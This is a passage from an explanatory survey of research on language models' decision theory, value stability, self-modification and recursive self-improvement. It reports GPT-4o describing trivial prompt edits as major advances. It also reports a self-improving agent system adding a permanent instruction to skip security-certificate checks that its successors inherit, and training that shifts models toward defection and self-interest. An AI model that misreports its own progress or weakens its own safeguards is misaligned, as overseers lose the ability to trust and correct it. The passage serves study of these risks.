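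Few of these results bear on updatelessness, because EDT and UDT agents both take one box in the standard problem. Counterfactual mugging would distinguish them, as would Newcomb's problem with both boxes transparent. In one sample question from *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), a woman about to face the transparent version could wear a sleep mask. An EDT agent has a reason to wear one, because it will take both boxes once it sees the $1 million, and a good predictor will foresee this. An updateless agent doesn't need the mask. But a model that answers such a question correctly shows only that it understands the difference.

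The best evidence that training history matters comes from an experiment on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6. In *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, researchers repeatedly had the model play the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself. Each player got 1 point if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 2 points and the other player lost 1. The model answered each prompt 16 times, and each answer's score was its average payoff against the other 15.

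This method of scoring favours defection. If eight of the 16 answers cooperate and eight defect, a cooperating answer averages (7 × 1 − 8 × 1)/15 = −0.07 points, while a defecting one averages (8 × 2)/15 = 1.07. Training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely, so the model defects more and more often. Yet each answer would get 1 point if all 16 cooperated and nothing if all defected.

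After 70 training steps, the model was 3.4 times as likely to give CDT as the correct decision theory. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two moved the other way. Responses describing cooperation with a copy as irrational rose from 0 of 20 before training to 18 of 20 afterwards.

The researchers chose a very simple setting to make the effect easy to see, and they don't know how large it would be in ordinary training. Other training might easily reverse it. The result still supports Soto's suggestion that a model's decision theory can depend on its history. It also counts against assuming that intelligence alone determines which decision theory a model adopts, although Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each preferred functional decision theory in all 100 trials. Developers can test for such changes, and Anthropic's *System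 Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 includes a decision theory evaluation.

### Whether a model's values survive reflection

In *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024), Lucassen, Henry and colleagues made an early attempt to study reflective stability in language models. They worried that training on long tasks would teach models to reconsider any part of a plan that no longer seemed worthwhile. If a model had a high-level aim that it would reject on reflection, such as obeying its developers, it might eventually reconsider that aim too.

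In one experiment, researchers told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old, to start solving quadratic equations by factoring, a method that was meant to fail. They interrupted the work at intervals to ask whether the model should change its method. GPT-4 became more likely to say yes shortly before it actually changed, while GPT-3.5 showed no such pattern.

In another experiment, Lucassen and colleagues asked the models to compare pairs of cards from the game Dominion and looked for cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. GPT-4 had far fewer cycles than GPT-3.5, and when shown one of its cycles, it always chose to remove it, under all six versions of the prompt. They took this as a sign that more capable models are more likely to abandon unstable preferences. But fixing an inconsistent ranking of cards is very different from giving up a goal, and GPT-4 could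 equally have had fewer cycles because its preferences were already more stable.

Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, tested a more direct form of self-modification. Six models started with an empty system prompt, the standing instructions that shape a model's replies. Each model could draft a new prompt, try it in conversations, adopt it, or declare that it had finished. In some runs the model had no assigned goal, in some it was told to make itself happier, and in others to make itself better in whatever sense it chose. Each model had nine runs, usually with a limit of 20 rewrites.

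For the runs aimed at improvement, Stroganov then compared answers written under successive prompts. The model itself judged the answers under its earlier prompt, without being told which prompt had produced each one.

| Model | Runs in which it chose to stop | New prompt gave the better answer | Old prompt gave the better answer | No reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
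| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 6 of 9 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 of 9 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 9 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

A sixth model, Gemini-3 Pro, stopped in two runs but was no longer available for the comparison. GPT-4o went through 101 versions in one run that Stroganov extended, and kept describing trivial changes of wording as major advances. GPT-5.1 made its answers worse more often than better. Most of the Claude models' successes came from their first rewrite, when the old prompt was empty. Of their six later changes, two were better, two were worse and two made no difference. These models often couldn't tell whether they had improved themselves, even without an adversary or a program designed to fool them.

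Their stated values changed much less. Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared in the prompts of all six models and persisted even through 100 rewrites. But Stroganov measured the content of the prompts, not the models' behavior. The models also couldn't change their weights, the numbers adjusted in training that largely determine how a model behaves. The same trained network wrote every version, so it isn't surprising that similar values kept coming back. The assigned task also made a difference. When told to make itself happier, GPT-4o stopped describing itself as an AI in all three runs.

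*The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) compares the values that simulated characters expressed in their first two conversations with those they expressed over all their conversations. By the stricter of two measures, 1.9% to 6.4% of characters changed, depending on the model. Factual answers are often much less stable. In *Who Flips?* (2026), seven leading models abandoned their answers to general-knowledge questions between 17.5% and 97.3% of the time when shown a counter-argument. Telling a model that it had written the counter-argument itself raised the rate by 7.1 percentage points on average. If a model's goals were as easy to argue away as some of these answers, they probably wouldn't survive long reflection, but the study didn't test goals.

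### Rewriting oneself and training a successor

The theory of reflective stability concerns an agent that chooses its own successor, but today's models change mostly because developers train them, deciding what to reward and which version to keep. The theorem of Everitt and colleagues covers only modifications that an agent chooses for itself, so it doesn't apply to these changes. Kimi K2.6, for example, didn't choose to become more sympathetic to CDT. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), training on subtly harmful medical advice likewise shifted two models' self-interest scores, and the shift grew with the share of harmful advice. Training on correct advice had no such effect.

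AI systems also help with this work. For example, Anthropic lists translating prompts for safety evaluations among the internal uses of Claude Mythos 5. This differs from an AI choosing its own goals. An AI that writes training data or designs tests may influence its successor's values, but people can still reject the result.

In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) survey systems that revise themselves and sometimes also the procedure that produces later revisions. Human approval may remain part of the process. They find that studies of systems that revise this procedure focus on capability gains, and rarely also check whether the system still stays within its constraints and whether people can still intervene effectively.

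One experiment tested whether an AI system's successors would inherit a security fault from contaminated tasks. In the system, called Hyperagents, one agent modifies both a second agent, which carries out tasks, and its own method of making improvements. Researchers gave the system tasks that used security certificates no outside authority had approved, and it responded by adding a permanent instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on clean tasks.
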